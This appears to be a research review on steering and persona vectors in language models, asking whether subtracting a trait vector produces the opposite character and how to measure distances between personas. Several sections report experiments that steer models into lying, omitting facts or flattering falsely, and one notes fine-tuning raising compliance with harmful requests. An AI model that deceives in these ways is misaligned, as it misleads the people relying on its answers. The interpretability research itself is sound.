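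*The Steerable Self* (2026) compares three ways of steering Big Five traits in small Llama chat models. Adding a difference-in-means vector, the kind described above, gave the most consistent response in both directions and raised the judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer. Neither ablation nor steering with the direction of a probe, a small classifier that detects the trait, reliably changed behaviour. The two-way response means that the vector can both increase and decrease the trait, but whether decreasing it produces an opposite character depends on what the low scores describe.

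### Altruism in money games

Researchers can use games with money to measure behaviour without asking a judge how kind an answer sounds. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) made an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from answers to 50 moral dilemmas, contrasting those given under altruistic instructions with those given under self-interested ones. The model then played six games, including the Dictator Game, in which it receives $100 and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say.

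The unsteered model gave $15 on average. Adding three times the altruism vector raised the average to $55, more than half of the money. Subtracting the vector had weaker and more variable effects. The model became slightly more selfish as the coefficient fell to −2. Below −2, it offered more money again, both in the Dictator Game and in the Ultimatum Game, where the second player can reject the split and leave both with nothing.

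A selfish player has a reason to make decent offers in the Ultimatum Game, because a rejection leaves both players with nothing. That reason is absent in the Dictator Game, so the rise in gifts there is hard to describe as selfishness. Gifts started at $15, which left little room for them to fall, but that limit would only make them level off near zero, not rise.

The model's language changed more consistently than the amounts it gave. In the Dictator Game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at a coefficient of −3, compared with 0.2 times without steering and 0.02 times at +3. The negatively steered model used the language of payoff maximisation but gave away more than a payoff maximiser would. Someone who read only its explanations might conclude that subtraction had produced a selfish persona.

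Sun and Zhang found a similar gap for forgiveness. Adding a forgiveness vector raised the judge's ratings in every game, but in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. After a betrayal in a trust game, for instance, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious sum of around $30. Subtracting the vector barely changed ratings in some games, and it made the model sound more forgiving in some versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Feng and colleagues' scores also come from judges reading text, so they may measure how a model talks more than what it would do.

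Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not lie on a single axis, but they also raise another explanation. The default model received altruism ratings similar to those of the model with selfish instructions, and its activations contained similar amounts of the altruism vector. If the default model was already close to the selfish examples, subtraction moved it past them, and erratic behaviour there would not be surprising even if the two traits do lie on a single axis. Subtracting the vector from a model with altruistic instructions would help to separate the two explanations, because subtraction would first move that model towards the selfish examples.

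As coefficients approached ±5, the model's choices stopped matching its stated reasoning and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so Sun and Zhang concentrate on coefficients between −3 and 3. They also note that *Persona vectors* found steering towards a trait generally more effective than steering away from it. Feng and colleagues' table does not show this general pattern. For five of the ten traits, one step of subtraction changed the score more than one step of addition did, and the default model already showed three of those five traits strongly.

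### How much room a trait has

A trait that a model already shows strongly has little room to increase. Zeng and colleagues measured this for 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover general personality and style, clinical conversations, primary-school teaching, and work as an autonomous agent. For each trait, they recorded the score without steering, B, and the average gain Δ from steering at the highest strength, both on a scale of 0 to 100. They then sorted the traits into three classes:

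- *natural*, if B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10, so the model already shows the trait and steering adds little
- *steerable*, if B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10
- *intractable*, if B is below 70 and steering still adds no more than 10 points, or if the researchers could not obtain a usable vector

In Qwen3-8B, 24 traits were natural, 28 steerable and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 29 were natural, 18 steerable and five intractable, not counting "evil", for which the researchers had no gpt-oss-20b vector. All nine agentic traits, including resourceful, collaborative and ethical, were natural in both models. Six of the 17 clinical traits were also natural in both, and a psychologist who had not seen the results judged those six and one other clinical trait desirable. Steering produced the largest gains for traits that developers try to avoid or at least do not encourage, such as hyperbole,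 impoliteness and hallucination.

Zeng and colleagues' audit used only coefficients from 0 to 2.5, so it doesn't show which good traits can be reversed. They never subtracted a vector systematically, which they list as a limitation. The audit instead measures how far each trait can be raised above its default level. A natural trait can rise very little, so adding its vector has little effect, but this doesn't show how the model would respond to subtraction. In Feng and colleagues' model, dependable and calm gained less than a point from addition but lost about 25 and 41 points under subtraction. Natural traits would therefore be the interesting ones to test in an audit that included subtraction.

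An intractable trait may still be present in some form. When Zeng and colleagues added their borrowed evil vector to the original gpt-oss-20b, the average evil score at the best setting was 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4, so many answers must have been near one end of the scale or the other. When the model still refused, it often did so in its written reasoning, before the answer. This experiment also added a vector instead of subtracting one, so it does not show that reversing a good trait leads to evil.

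The experiments with pairs of traits are more relevant to whole characters, because inverting a persona would require changing many traits at once. Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at a time to Qwen3-8B, at full strength, for all 171 pairs of its 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than they did when steered alone. All 40 consisted of two steerable traits, and they made up a third of such pairs. Steering a model towards several unusual traits at once can therefore produce less of each. The combined vectors may have been too strong, but anyone trying to build a Waluigi by flipping traits one by one would face the same problem.

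### Honesty and lying

Honesty seems better suited to reversal, since an honest answer to a factual question and a lie do look like opposites. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, studied lying in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some scenarios included an instruction to deceive. Others gave the model only an incentive, and it sometimes deceived anyway. Luikham made separate vectors from the instructed and spontaneous cases, and distinguished fabrication (stating something false) from omission (leaving out the relevant fact). GPT-4.1-mini again scored the answers from 0 to 100.

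In the scenarios with only an incentive, the fabrication score was 6.2 without steering. Adding the vector from instructed fabrication raised it to 84.8, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 1.3. Subtraction had a smaller effect mostly because the model rarely fabricated to begin with. The omission score started at 49.7, so it could move substantially in either direction. Adding the instructed vector raised it to 75.5, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 17.4, so the two changes were fairly similar in size.

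Subtraction worked well on a model that was already lying. When the model was instructed to fabricate, its score was 92.8, and subtracting the vector from instructed lies lowered it to 6.9. This moved the model back towards the honest answers used as the contrast when building that vector. Subtracting the vector from spontaneous lies lowered the score only to 37.8.

Luikham also examined the few cases in which the model had fabricated without an instruction. Subtracting the instructed vector made 96.55% of these answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous one made 86.2% honest. The sample was small, and the percentages match 28 and 25 cases out of 29. Steering with six random directions of the same strength made 35% of the answers honest on average. The deception vectors clearly had more effect than random ones, but almost any disturbance could correct about a third of the fabrications.

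This test counts an answer as "honest" if its fabrication score is below 50. Such an answer could tell the whole truth, hedge, or withhold the fact without inventing a false one. The test therefore shows that subtraction removed the fabrication, but the omission scores are needed to determine whether the answers became candid.

The best token position for measuring a steering vector also differed from the best one for detecting deception. Luikham got the strongest steering from activations at the last token of the prompt. In the spontaneous scenarios, a probe at that token distinguished honest from deceptive cases with only 53% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Together with the failure of probe steering in *The Steerable Self*, this suggests that a direction can be good for either separating two behaviours or steering a model from one to the other without being good for both.

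In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed an honesty vector for each layer from 200 pairs of prompts that asked for a lie or for the truth, and applied the vectors at layers 10 to 15. When told to lie, the model still answered honestly 20% of the time. Adding the honesty vectors raised this to 60%, and subtracting them lowered it to 0%.

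Zero honesty is weak evidence of a complete reversal here, because the prompt had already asked for lies. Subtraction only removed the remaining honest answers from a model that was mostly lying. A better test of inversion would subtract honesty from a model with no reason to lie. Huan and colleagues report something close to this in their measurements of how steering affected accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The unsteered model scored 61.3%, and with half the honesty vector subtracted it scored 57.1%. A model that knew the answers and systematically lied about them would score far lower, probably below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Subtracting half the vector is a weaker intervention than subtracting all of it, so this is not conclusive, but subtraction seems to have strengthened an existing intention to lie without creating one.

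Subtraction did produce an opposite in one of their examples. They told the model to be a malicious liar and had it comment on a slightly burnt, bad-tasting cake. The model replied that the user had no talent in the kitchen. After the researchers subtracted a vector for malicious lies, it called the cake divine and compared it to the work of a Parisian pastry chef. The reply was still a lie, but a flattering one. They had made this vector by contrasting malicious lies with white lies, so the negative set contained kind falsehoods like this one.

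Huan and colleagues also found that steering a lying model towards honesty shifted its activations towards those of truthful answers, but not in a straight line. They suggest several possible reasons. The prompts used to create the vector may have differed from those behind the truthful answers, or the direction that best captures the variation between lies and truths may miss the centre of the truthful group. The opposite of lying may also be a region rather than a single point, with the vector as one path into it.

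This is a conjecture that they did not test. If anything, it seems more plausible for lies than for the truth. Australia has one capital, but when the researchers told the model to lie about it, the intermediate layers produced Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and even New York as candidates. An instruction to reverse an honest answer does not determine which false answer to give. If the same holds for personas, reversing an honesty vector would produce one of many possible dishonest characters, not a unique opposite.

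### Sycophancy

The opposite of a sycophant could be someone who gives an honest opinion or someone who disagrees with everything. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested both subtraction of a sycophancy vector and addition of vectors for sceptical and agreeable characters. They used Gemma 2 27B, from Google, and Qwen 3 32B. In each of 300 philosophical questions, the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. The main measure is

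s = log p(agreeing answer) − log p(other answer)

so a positive s means that the model prefers to agree. Without steering, s was 1.01 for Gemma and 3.00 for Qwen, and the two models agreed with the user 59.7% and 84% of the time.

The researchers made the sycophancy vector by contrastive activation addition, using about 2,000 other questions. Subtracting it lowered s by 0.88 in Gemma and 1.97 in Qwen. To see whether this had produced a contrarian, they gave the steered Qwen model eight true and eight false factual claims. It answered all 16 correctly, as the unsteered model did, and agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. So subtraction made the model less sycophantic without making it disagree with everything. Sixteen claims are few, and a single AI reviewer graded the answers knowing which vector had produced each one. But a contrarian would have disputed the true claims, which would have been hard to miss.

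The character vectors came from the library published with *The Assistant Axis*, and each is the difference between the model in a role and the model as its default assistant. Adding the vectors for a skeptic, a devil's advocate and a judge lowered s in both models. Their average effect was 68% of the sycophancy vector's in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. This measure slightly overstates the roles' effect. In Qwen, the judge vector lowered s by 1.70 but reduced the share of agreeing answers by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the sycophancy vector.

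In Gemma, adding agreeable roles raised sycophancy much less than adding sceptical roles lowered it. The peacekeeper changed s by −0.05, the pacifist by +0.10 and the collaborator by +0.05. The average rise of 0.03 is about a twentieth of the average fall from the sceptical roles. If characters worked like numbers on a line, the rise and fall should have been similar in size. Gemma agreed with the user only 59.7% of the time, so there was room for an increase. Perhaps the default assistant is already so close to a peacekeeper in this respect that adding the role changes little.

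The Qwen results are less informative about agreeable characters because the model started at 84%. Tuning each vector's strength on separate questions also gave the peacekeeper and collaborator vectors negative coefficients, so those runs steered Qwen away from the two roles and did not test what adding the vectors does. The pacifist vector, at its selected strength, made the model repeat itself endlessly.

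The results of the same tuning also make a vector's sign harder to interpret. Adding the contrarian vector made Gemma less sycophantic, as expected. In Qwen, subtracting it had this effect, lowering s by 2.27, as much as adding the devil's advocate did. If the negative of a persona vector were the opposite persona, subtracting the contrarian should have made Qwen more sycophantic. The scientist role changed sign between the models in the same way.

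Part of this effect may have had little to do with contrarians. Random vectors of the same strength lowered s in Qwen by an average of 1.10 when subtracted and 0.76 when added, though the effects varied widely. Qwen's preference for agreement seems to weaken under almost any disturbance, much as a third of Llama's spontaneous fabrications did. In Gemma, random vectors changed s by only about −0.2, so its results are easier to interpret. Without such controls, a researcher could attribute a trait's decline to the subtracted vector when a random one would have had the same effect.

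### Answers that move the wrong way

Averages also hide large differences between individual answers. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested contrastive activation addition on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour or attitude. For each dataset, they made a vector from 250 examples and measured how adding it to Llama 2 7B Chat changed the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour. The preference increased on average, but it decreased in about a third of all cases. The share of decreases ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

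Most of these experiments added the vector, but the result has a consequence for subtraction. Let m(h) be the model's preference for the behaviour when its activation is h, and let g be the gradient of m, the direction in which the preference rises fastest. For a small step,

m(h + v) − m(h) ≈ g·v

m(h − v) − m(h) ≈ −g·v

If adding v weakens the behaviour on some question, then g·v is negative there, and subtracting v should strengthen the behaviour. This approximation gets worse for large steps, as the lopsided results above suggest, but researchers who subtract an honesty vector should still expect the model to become more honest on some questions. A single transcript in which a model turns nasty after a subtraction is therefore weak evidence about the vector, because it could come from a question where the effect is the opposite of the average.

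Braun and colleagues found two properties of the examples that predict how well a vector works. One is directional agreement, or how closely the activation differences from the individual pairs point in the same direction. When the differences are scattered, their average represents hardly any of them, and the steering effect is smaller and less reliable.

The other property is how well the two groups of examples separate along the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a follow-up thesis by the same first author, measures this with the discriminability index

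d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. Suppose that the averages are at +1 and −1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, then d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is only 1. For bell-shaped groups, about 31% of the examples with the behaviour would then lie on the side of the midpoint that belongs to the examples without it. The averages, and hence the steering vector, are the same in both cases.

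A low d′ makes it hard to say what either end of the vector represents. A model may show the behaviour clearly while already being well past the average for "without the behaviour". Pushing it further in that direction then has no obvious meaning, so calling the result the opposite trait would be guesswork.

More data does not appear to solve the problem. In the thesis, vectors from 150 examples already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500 in most datasets. Changing the prompts did not help much either. Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of writing them, with and without instructions and worked examples, and none was clearly best. Cosine similarities between the resulting vectors for a single behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Two researchers could therefore subtract nearly unrelated vectors for the same behaviour and get similar average results.

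The thesis concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for many behaviours, although its evidence comes from one small model and multiple-choice answers. For such behaviours, neither v nor −v corresponds closely to anything the model does. If subtracting v failed to produce the opposite trait, the vector would be at fault, and a different intervention might still produce that trait readily.

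## Whether opposite traits measured separately point in opposite directions

A vector and its negative are opposites by construction, so reversing a vector can't show whether a model represents calm and nervousness as opposites. To test this, researchers build a separate vector for each from its own examples and compare the two. They have done this for personality traits and emotions, and have run a related comparison on fine-tuned models. Some opposites pointed in strongly opposed directions, some looked unrelated, and some pointed in broadly similar directions. The results differ partly because the groups measured from different baselines.

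### Personality vectors

The best evidence for opposite directions comes from the ten personality vectors of Feng and colleagues, who report strongly negative cosines between the two poles of each Big Five dimension and take this as confirmation that the poles are antithetical. They also give values for four pairs from different dimensions:

| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | +0.751 |
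| Outgoing and careless | +0.635 |
| Nervous and careless | +0.601 |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 |

These values show that neither pair of vectors is exactly opposite. If the nervous vector were the calm vector reversed, its cosine with careless would be +0.714, but it is +0.601. If the careless vector were the dependable vector reversed, its cosine with calm would be −0.751, but it is −0.714. The differences are small, so the vectors in each pair could still be nearly opposite.

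The last row suggests that a negative cosine is not a reliable sign of opposite traits. Calm and careless are not antonyms, and Feng and colleagues define careless in fairly positive terms, as spontaneous, flexible and comfortable with improvisation. They attribute such correlations to stereotypes in the training text, where calm people tend to be reliable. Another possible reason is that the default model is already very calm and dependable. The vectors for those two traits may partly represent the model's default behavior, while the vectors for nervous and careless may partly represent a departure from it.

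Vectors that overlap this much can still have quite different effects. Two steps of the nervous vector made the model thoroughly nervous but raised carelessness only from 2.8 to 18.2, despite the cosine of 0.601.

A bigger problem is that a prompt that suppresses one pole can push the model towards the other, as the prompts for "consistent" do, so the vectors for two opposite poles are not independent of each other. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let a and b be the displacements of two poles from a neutral default, with equal lengths and at right angles, so that the poles are unrelated. Suppose that suppressing one trait moves the model a fraction k of the way to the other pole. The two trait vectors are then a − kb and b − ka, and their cosine is

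−2k / (1 + k²)

The cosine is 0 when k = 0, as it should be for unrelated traits, but it falls to −0.47 when k = 0.25 and to −0.8 when k = 0.5. Prompts that go only halfway to the opposite pole can therefore make unrelated traits look strongly opposed. Feng and colleagues would have seen much the same result whether or not the poles lie in opposite directions.

### Fine-tuned models

The main evidence against opposite traits pointing in opposite directions comes from *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026), a study of how raising one trait in a model changes others. The researchers chose 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation, spitefulness and care for the user. They raised one trait at a time in four ways: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with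 a judge's score as the reward. They then scored the changed model on all 24 traits. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

Some traits did move in opposite directions in the models' behaviour. A factor analysis, which identifies groups of traits that rise and fall together, found three groups that appeared in all three models. One group had agreeableness and care for the user at one end and punitiveness and spitefulness at the other. Narcissism and honesty-humility (roughly, sincerity and modesty) belonged mainly to separate groups, although in people they correlate at about −0.4.

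Hunter and colleagues also looked for this opposition in activations, using an earlier version of their traits and training data. They fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, one per trait, and ran each on 50 neutral prompts. For each copy, they took the average change in activations at layer 31 relative to the original model. The cosines between the resulting 24 directions were positive for all 276 pairs, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84.

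Much of this similarity is unrelated to particular traits. Fine-tuning moved all the copies in a common direction, which made up 52% of the length of a typical shift. This shared component contributes about 0.52² = 0.27 to the cosine between any two shifts. If two shifts were otherwise exact opposites, their cosine would be about 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46, and no pair was close to that.

Hunter and colleagues then removed the shared component and checked whether traits with opposite behaviour now pointed in opposite directions. They were no more opposed than random pairs (p = 0.68). Layers 18 and 27 gave consistent results. Of the six behavioural factors in this earlier dataset, only the empathy factor reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

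This result is easy to overstate because the "opposites" were different traits that had moved against each other in behaviour, such as honesty-humility and utilitarian ethics, or self-preservation and effort, rather than two poles of one trait. The neutral prompts are another limitation. A model trained to be spiteful may have no occasion for spite when someone asks an ordinary question, and the average shift would then miss most of what distinguishes it from a kind model. Finally, all 24 copies came from one fairly small base model.

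In the main experiments, training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standard deviations of the judge's scores, measured on a log-odds scale. Training for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08, and training for power-seeking lowered it by 0.04. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot explain this difference by itself. Something else would have to contribute, such as one trait being harder to change than the other. The comparison rests on few runs, because fine-tuning failed to raise honesty-humility in Qwen3.5-9B and Hunter and colleagues excluded that run.

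More generally, the effect of trait A on trait B only weakly predicted the effect of B on A after fine-tuning on examples (rank correlation 0.18), but predicted it better after reinforcement learning (0.56). The asymmetry therefore depends on the training method as well as on the traits.

Some of their results look a little like the Waluigi effect. Fine-tuning on cooperative answers made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests (by 0.84 on average) and more punitive (by 0.62). Fine-tuning on virtue ethics made them more spiteful. But the models had not become the opposite of what they were trained to be, and some of the damage occurred with any fine-tuning. In Qwen3.5-9B, compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 0.56 across the other traits' training runs. Across all 24 traits, the average shift in that model had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference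 between it and its base model. Further training seems to have undone part of the assistant training, which is a simpler explanation than training on a good trait also strengthening its opposite.

### Emotion vectors

Emotions allow a more direct test, because happy and sad are opposites in the ordinary sense. The largest study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its activations on them. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged its activations and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. They also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most. No prompt told the model to suppress an emotion, so the vectors avoid the problem with Feng and colleagues' pairs.

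The vectors for pleasant and unpleasant emotions, such as joy and sadness, had negative cosine similarities. The 171 vectors varied most along a line from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which accounted for 26% of the variance. An emotion's position on this line had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant it is. A second line roughly matched arousal, or intensity.

In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026) give some cosines for a small cybersecurity model, using the same kind of centring. The cosine was 0.97 between happy and joyful, and −0.83 between optimistic and upset. They chose the second pair to illustrate opposition, but its angle is about 146°, well short of 180°. Joyful and calm emotions were only weakly related, although both are pleasant.

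A line from pleasant to unpleasant emotions also appears in a model that has had no assistant training. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B with 205,200 new stories. The line along which the emotion representations varied most accounted for 26.7% of the variance and correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness. The correlation was already 0.48 in the fixed vectors that the model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them.

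Hollowell's line ran from optimistic, kind and cheerful at one end to terrified, hysterical and frightened at the other. Moving a kind character straight along this line would produce a frightened character, not a cruel one. The main axis of a space can pass close to a trait without having that trait's opposite at the far end.

The direction of the line may also change from layer to layer. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found a line for pleasantness in two other open models, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. But when one of these models, Apertus-8B, processed stories it had written, the cosine between directions at different layers never exceeded 0.49 in absolute value. Two emotions that are opposed along a direction at one layer might therefore not be opposed along that same direction a few layers later.

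Results from small models seem to contradict this. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, made vectors for 20 emotions and found that no pair of opposites had a negative cosine in any model. The cosine was 0.322 between happy and sad in SmolLM2 and 0.182 between loving and hostile in Mistral 7B. Jeong suggests that small models may lack the capacity to organise emotions by valence, but also warns that activations in these models tend to lie in a narrow cone, which would raise the cosines.

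A more basic difference is the baseline each study subtracted. Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all emotions and used neutral text only to find directions to remove. Jeong's cosines are therefore closer to the three-point test, which measures both poles from a neutral default.

### What centring does to cosines

Subtracting the average of a set of vectors forces some of them to point away from each other. Suppose that n vectors have the same length r and sum to zero, as they do after centring. The squared length of their sum is zero, and multiplying it out gives n terms for the vectors with themselves and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs. Writing c̄ for the average cosine over all pairs,

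0 = nr² + n(n − 1)r²c̄

so

c̄ = −1/(n − 1)

When persona vectors are measured from their mean, the average cosine between them has to be −0.11 with ten vectors, −0.5 with three, and −1 with two. Any two personas therefore look like exact opposites when measured this way, whether they are a helpful assistant and a villain or a helpful assistant and a pirate.

Centring can strongly affect some pairs of emotions even though the formula gives an average cosine of only −0.006 across all pairs of the 171 emotions. Many emotion words are near-synonyms, and if the list contained just two tight families, one pleasant and one unpleasant, every cosine between the families would be close to −1, however many words each contained. The real list is far more varied, since the direction that explains the most variance accounts for only about 27% of it in Claude and Gemma, and 39% in the cybersecurity model.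 The −0.83 for optimistic and upset is therefore probably more than an artefact. Still, it describes two emotions on opposite sides of the average emotion, which depends on the words in the list and need not resemble a neutral state.

The choice of reference point can change the sign of a cosine even when nothing about the model changes. Take three points that are all the same distance apart, and call them neutral, happy and sad:

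| Measured from | Angle between happy and sad | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60° | +0.5 |
| The average of all three | 120° | −0.5 |
| The midpoint of happy and sad | 180° | −1 |

The way these vectors are built doesn't make happy any more the opposite of sad than of neutral. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, unrelated points tend to be about equally far apart, so we should expect a cosine near +0.5 between two unrelated states measured from a third. This makes Jeong's positive values less surprising. When the models wrote the emotional text themselves, most had an average cosine between 0.36 and 0.63 over all pairs of emotions.

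We can estimate what Jeong's values would have been with centring. If n vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of c̄, the squared length of their mean is

s = (1 + (n − 1)c̄) / n

If every vector makes about the same angle with the mean, subtracting the mean changes a pair's cosine from c to (c − s)/(1 − s), where s is the average cosine over all pairs, counting each vector paired with itself. In SmolLM2 the average cosine between different vectors was 0.357, so s is 0.39, and the cosine for happy and sad drops from 0.322 to about −0.11. In Mistral 7B the average was 0.439, so s is 0.47, and the cosine for loving and hostile drops from 0.182 to about −0.53. A typical pair among 20 centred vectors would have a cosine of −0.05. By this estimate, loving and hostile are clearly opposed relative to the average emotion, while happy and sad barely are.

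Each reference point has a drawback. Measuring from neutral text better addresses whether two characters depart from an ordinary one in opposite directions. But every emotional story differs from neutral text in ways unrelated to its particular emotion, such as having characters and a plot, and these shared differences raise the measured similarity between vectors. Any error in the neutral average has the same effect, because every vector contains it. Centring removes these shared differences, but it also removes anything that opposite emotions really have in common.

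Intensity may be one thing that opposite traits share. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked two open models to classify the emotions in Reddit comments. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart from the models' activations and used its accuracy as the distance between them. On a two-dimensional map of these distances, neutral was near the corner of a V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Human ratings have a similar shape, because strong feelings of either kind tend to be high in arousal.

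If the map is right, happy and sad differ from neutral in opposite directions on valence but in the same direction on arousal. With neutral at the origin, happy is at (p, q) and sad is at (−p, q), where p is the difference in valence and q is the difference in arousal. The cosine between them is then (q² − p²)/(p² + q²), which is −1 only if q is zero. If both are measured from their midpoint instead, q drops out and the cosine is −1.

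The map is fairly rough, though. In one of the two models, Gemma-2-9B, the classifiers averaged over 90% accuracy, so most emotions were almost equally far apart and a two-dimensional map could show only a small part of the structure. Choi and Weber still found the same broad picture with other measures of distance, and they describe the departure from a straight line as modest.

### What the reference point leaves unexplained

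The reference point explains much, but not all, of the difference between positive and negative cosines. After the rough correction, happy and sad in SmolLM2 are still far less opposed than optimistic and upset in the cybersecurity model. The remaining gap could come from comparing different pairs in different models, or from Jeong averaging 10 stories per emotion where Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues averaged 360. Small models could also be worse at separating emotions by valence, as Jeong suggests, though the figure for loving and hostile in Mistral 7B is evidence against a general failure.

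Centring does not explain the result from fine-tuned models either. Hunter and colleagues removed the component along the average shift, so the 24 remainders necessarily summed to zero. They had in effect centred their vectors, much as the emotion researchers did, which must have made the average cosine slightly negative, at about −0.04. Comparing the supposed opposites with random pairs allows for this, because centring affects both alike. The same comparison would be useful for Feng and colleagues' vectors, because calm and careless are strongly opposed there.

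The remaining differences are in what the researchers measured. Emotion vectors come from text in which a character feels something, while Feng and colleagues' vectors come from answers in which the model acts out a trait. Hunter and colleagues' shifts come from neutral prompts, where the trait may hardly show. A model could quite possibly represent happy and sad as near-opposites when it reads about them, even if training it to be cheerful and training it to be gloomy change its activations in unrelated ways.

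The main propensity experiments included models that could be used to test this, because Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned towards both the high and low ends of seven of the traits. Comparing the activation shifts of a trait's two models, on prompts that bring out the trait and with the shared drift removed, would show whether training towards opposite poles moves a model in opposite directions. The shared drift would have to be estimated from models trained on unrelated material, because subtracting the average of the two models' shifts would always leave exact opposites, with a cosine of −1.

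## What closeness between two personas means and how to measure it

Even if later work shows that two traits point in exactly opposite directions, the characters that have them could be close together or far apart, because sharing an axis doesn't determine the distance between them. Calling an inverted persona close to the default assistant only makes sense relative to something else, such as the distances to other characters.

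In a made-up example with three dimensions, the first number stands for what every character in an English chat has in common, the second for kindness and the third for nautical talk. The assistant is at (10, 2, 0), a villain is at (10, −2, 0) and a pirate of middling kindness is at (10, 0, 3). The villain is 4 away from the assistant, and the pirate is slightly nearer, at √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. A more flamboyant pirate at (10, 0, 6) would be about 6.3 away, farther than the villain. The assistant and the villain are at the same opposite points on the kindness axis in both cases, so measuring that axis alone can't show whether the villain is close to the assistant compared with other characters.

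The table compares four measures on this example, all taken from the assistant.

| Measure | Villain | Pirate at (10, 0, 3) | Pirate at (10, 0, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 4.0 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Raw cosine | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Cosine after subtracting (10, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance as a share of the assistant's length | 39% | 35% | 62% |

### What each measure leaves out

The raw cosines are all high because the first number, which the characters share, is much larger than the others. Real activations have the same problem. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) estimated the average cosine between unrelated questions in ten models and got values from 0.79 to 0.98. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traced such high values in earlier models to a few dimensions that dominate the cosine between any two tokens. A villain with a cosine of 0.92 to the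 assistant might therefore be no more similar to it than one arbitrary question is to another. One remedy is to rescale the cosine c to (c − μ)/(1 − μ), where μ is the average cosine between unrelated pairs. This gives 0 for a typical unrelated pair and 1 for an identical one.

The baseline has to come from the same model and the same kind of token. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared only the last tokens of different prompts and found average cosines of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model but about 0.8 in Pythia. The code-switching study averaged over the tokens of each question and found baselines of 0.87 and 0.88 in two Llama models.

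Subtracting a neutral default removes the shared content, but the resulting cosine depends on the reference point, as it did for emotion vectors. In the example, the villain then has a cosine of −1 with the assistant, and both pirates have a cosine of 0 because they differ only in length, which cosine ignores. Cosine therefore ranks the villain as the least similar character even when it is nearer to the assistant than a pirate is. Ordinary distance doesn't depend on the reference point, since subtracting the same vector from both points leaves it unchanged.

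But a distance of 4 means little until we know how much the assistant's own answers vary. If their kindness has a standard deviation of 2, the villain is only two standard deviations away, and some ordinary answers will be much of the way toward the villain. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the villain is eight standard deviations away.

This variation seems to be large in real models. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B answered questions on 30 topics under prompts for opposite ends of each Big Five dimension. They picked out the neurons that responded to the difference and plotted their activity on a simplified map. The most distant topics within one dimension were about as far apart as two different dimensions. That comparison uses the largest gap within a dimension, so it overstates the effect of a typical change of topic. In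 *The Assistant Axis*, the directions that distinguish characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary assistant responses. Much of the rest probably reflects the topic and phrasing of the responses.

The measured distance between two personas also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built an assistant vector in each of several languages by contrasting the assistant with five roles very unlike it. The average cosine with the English vector was 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.71 for those with little. The vector's length, which is the distance between the assistant and the average of the five roles, was 17.5 in the first group and 8.9 in the second. Activations may be generally shorter in the second group, which would account for some of the difference. Still, a claim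 about how far a villain is from the assistant should specify the language.

Researchers can avoid choosing units by ranking the inverted persona among many others, since a ranking needs only the order. But the rank depends on which other personas are included. A villain will probably rank as distant among courteous professionals and as fairly close among ghosts and sea monsters. Ranks also don't show when personas are nearly tied.

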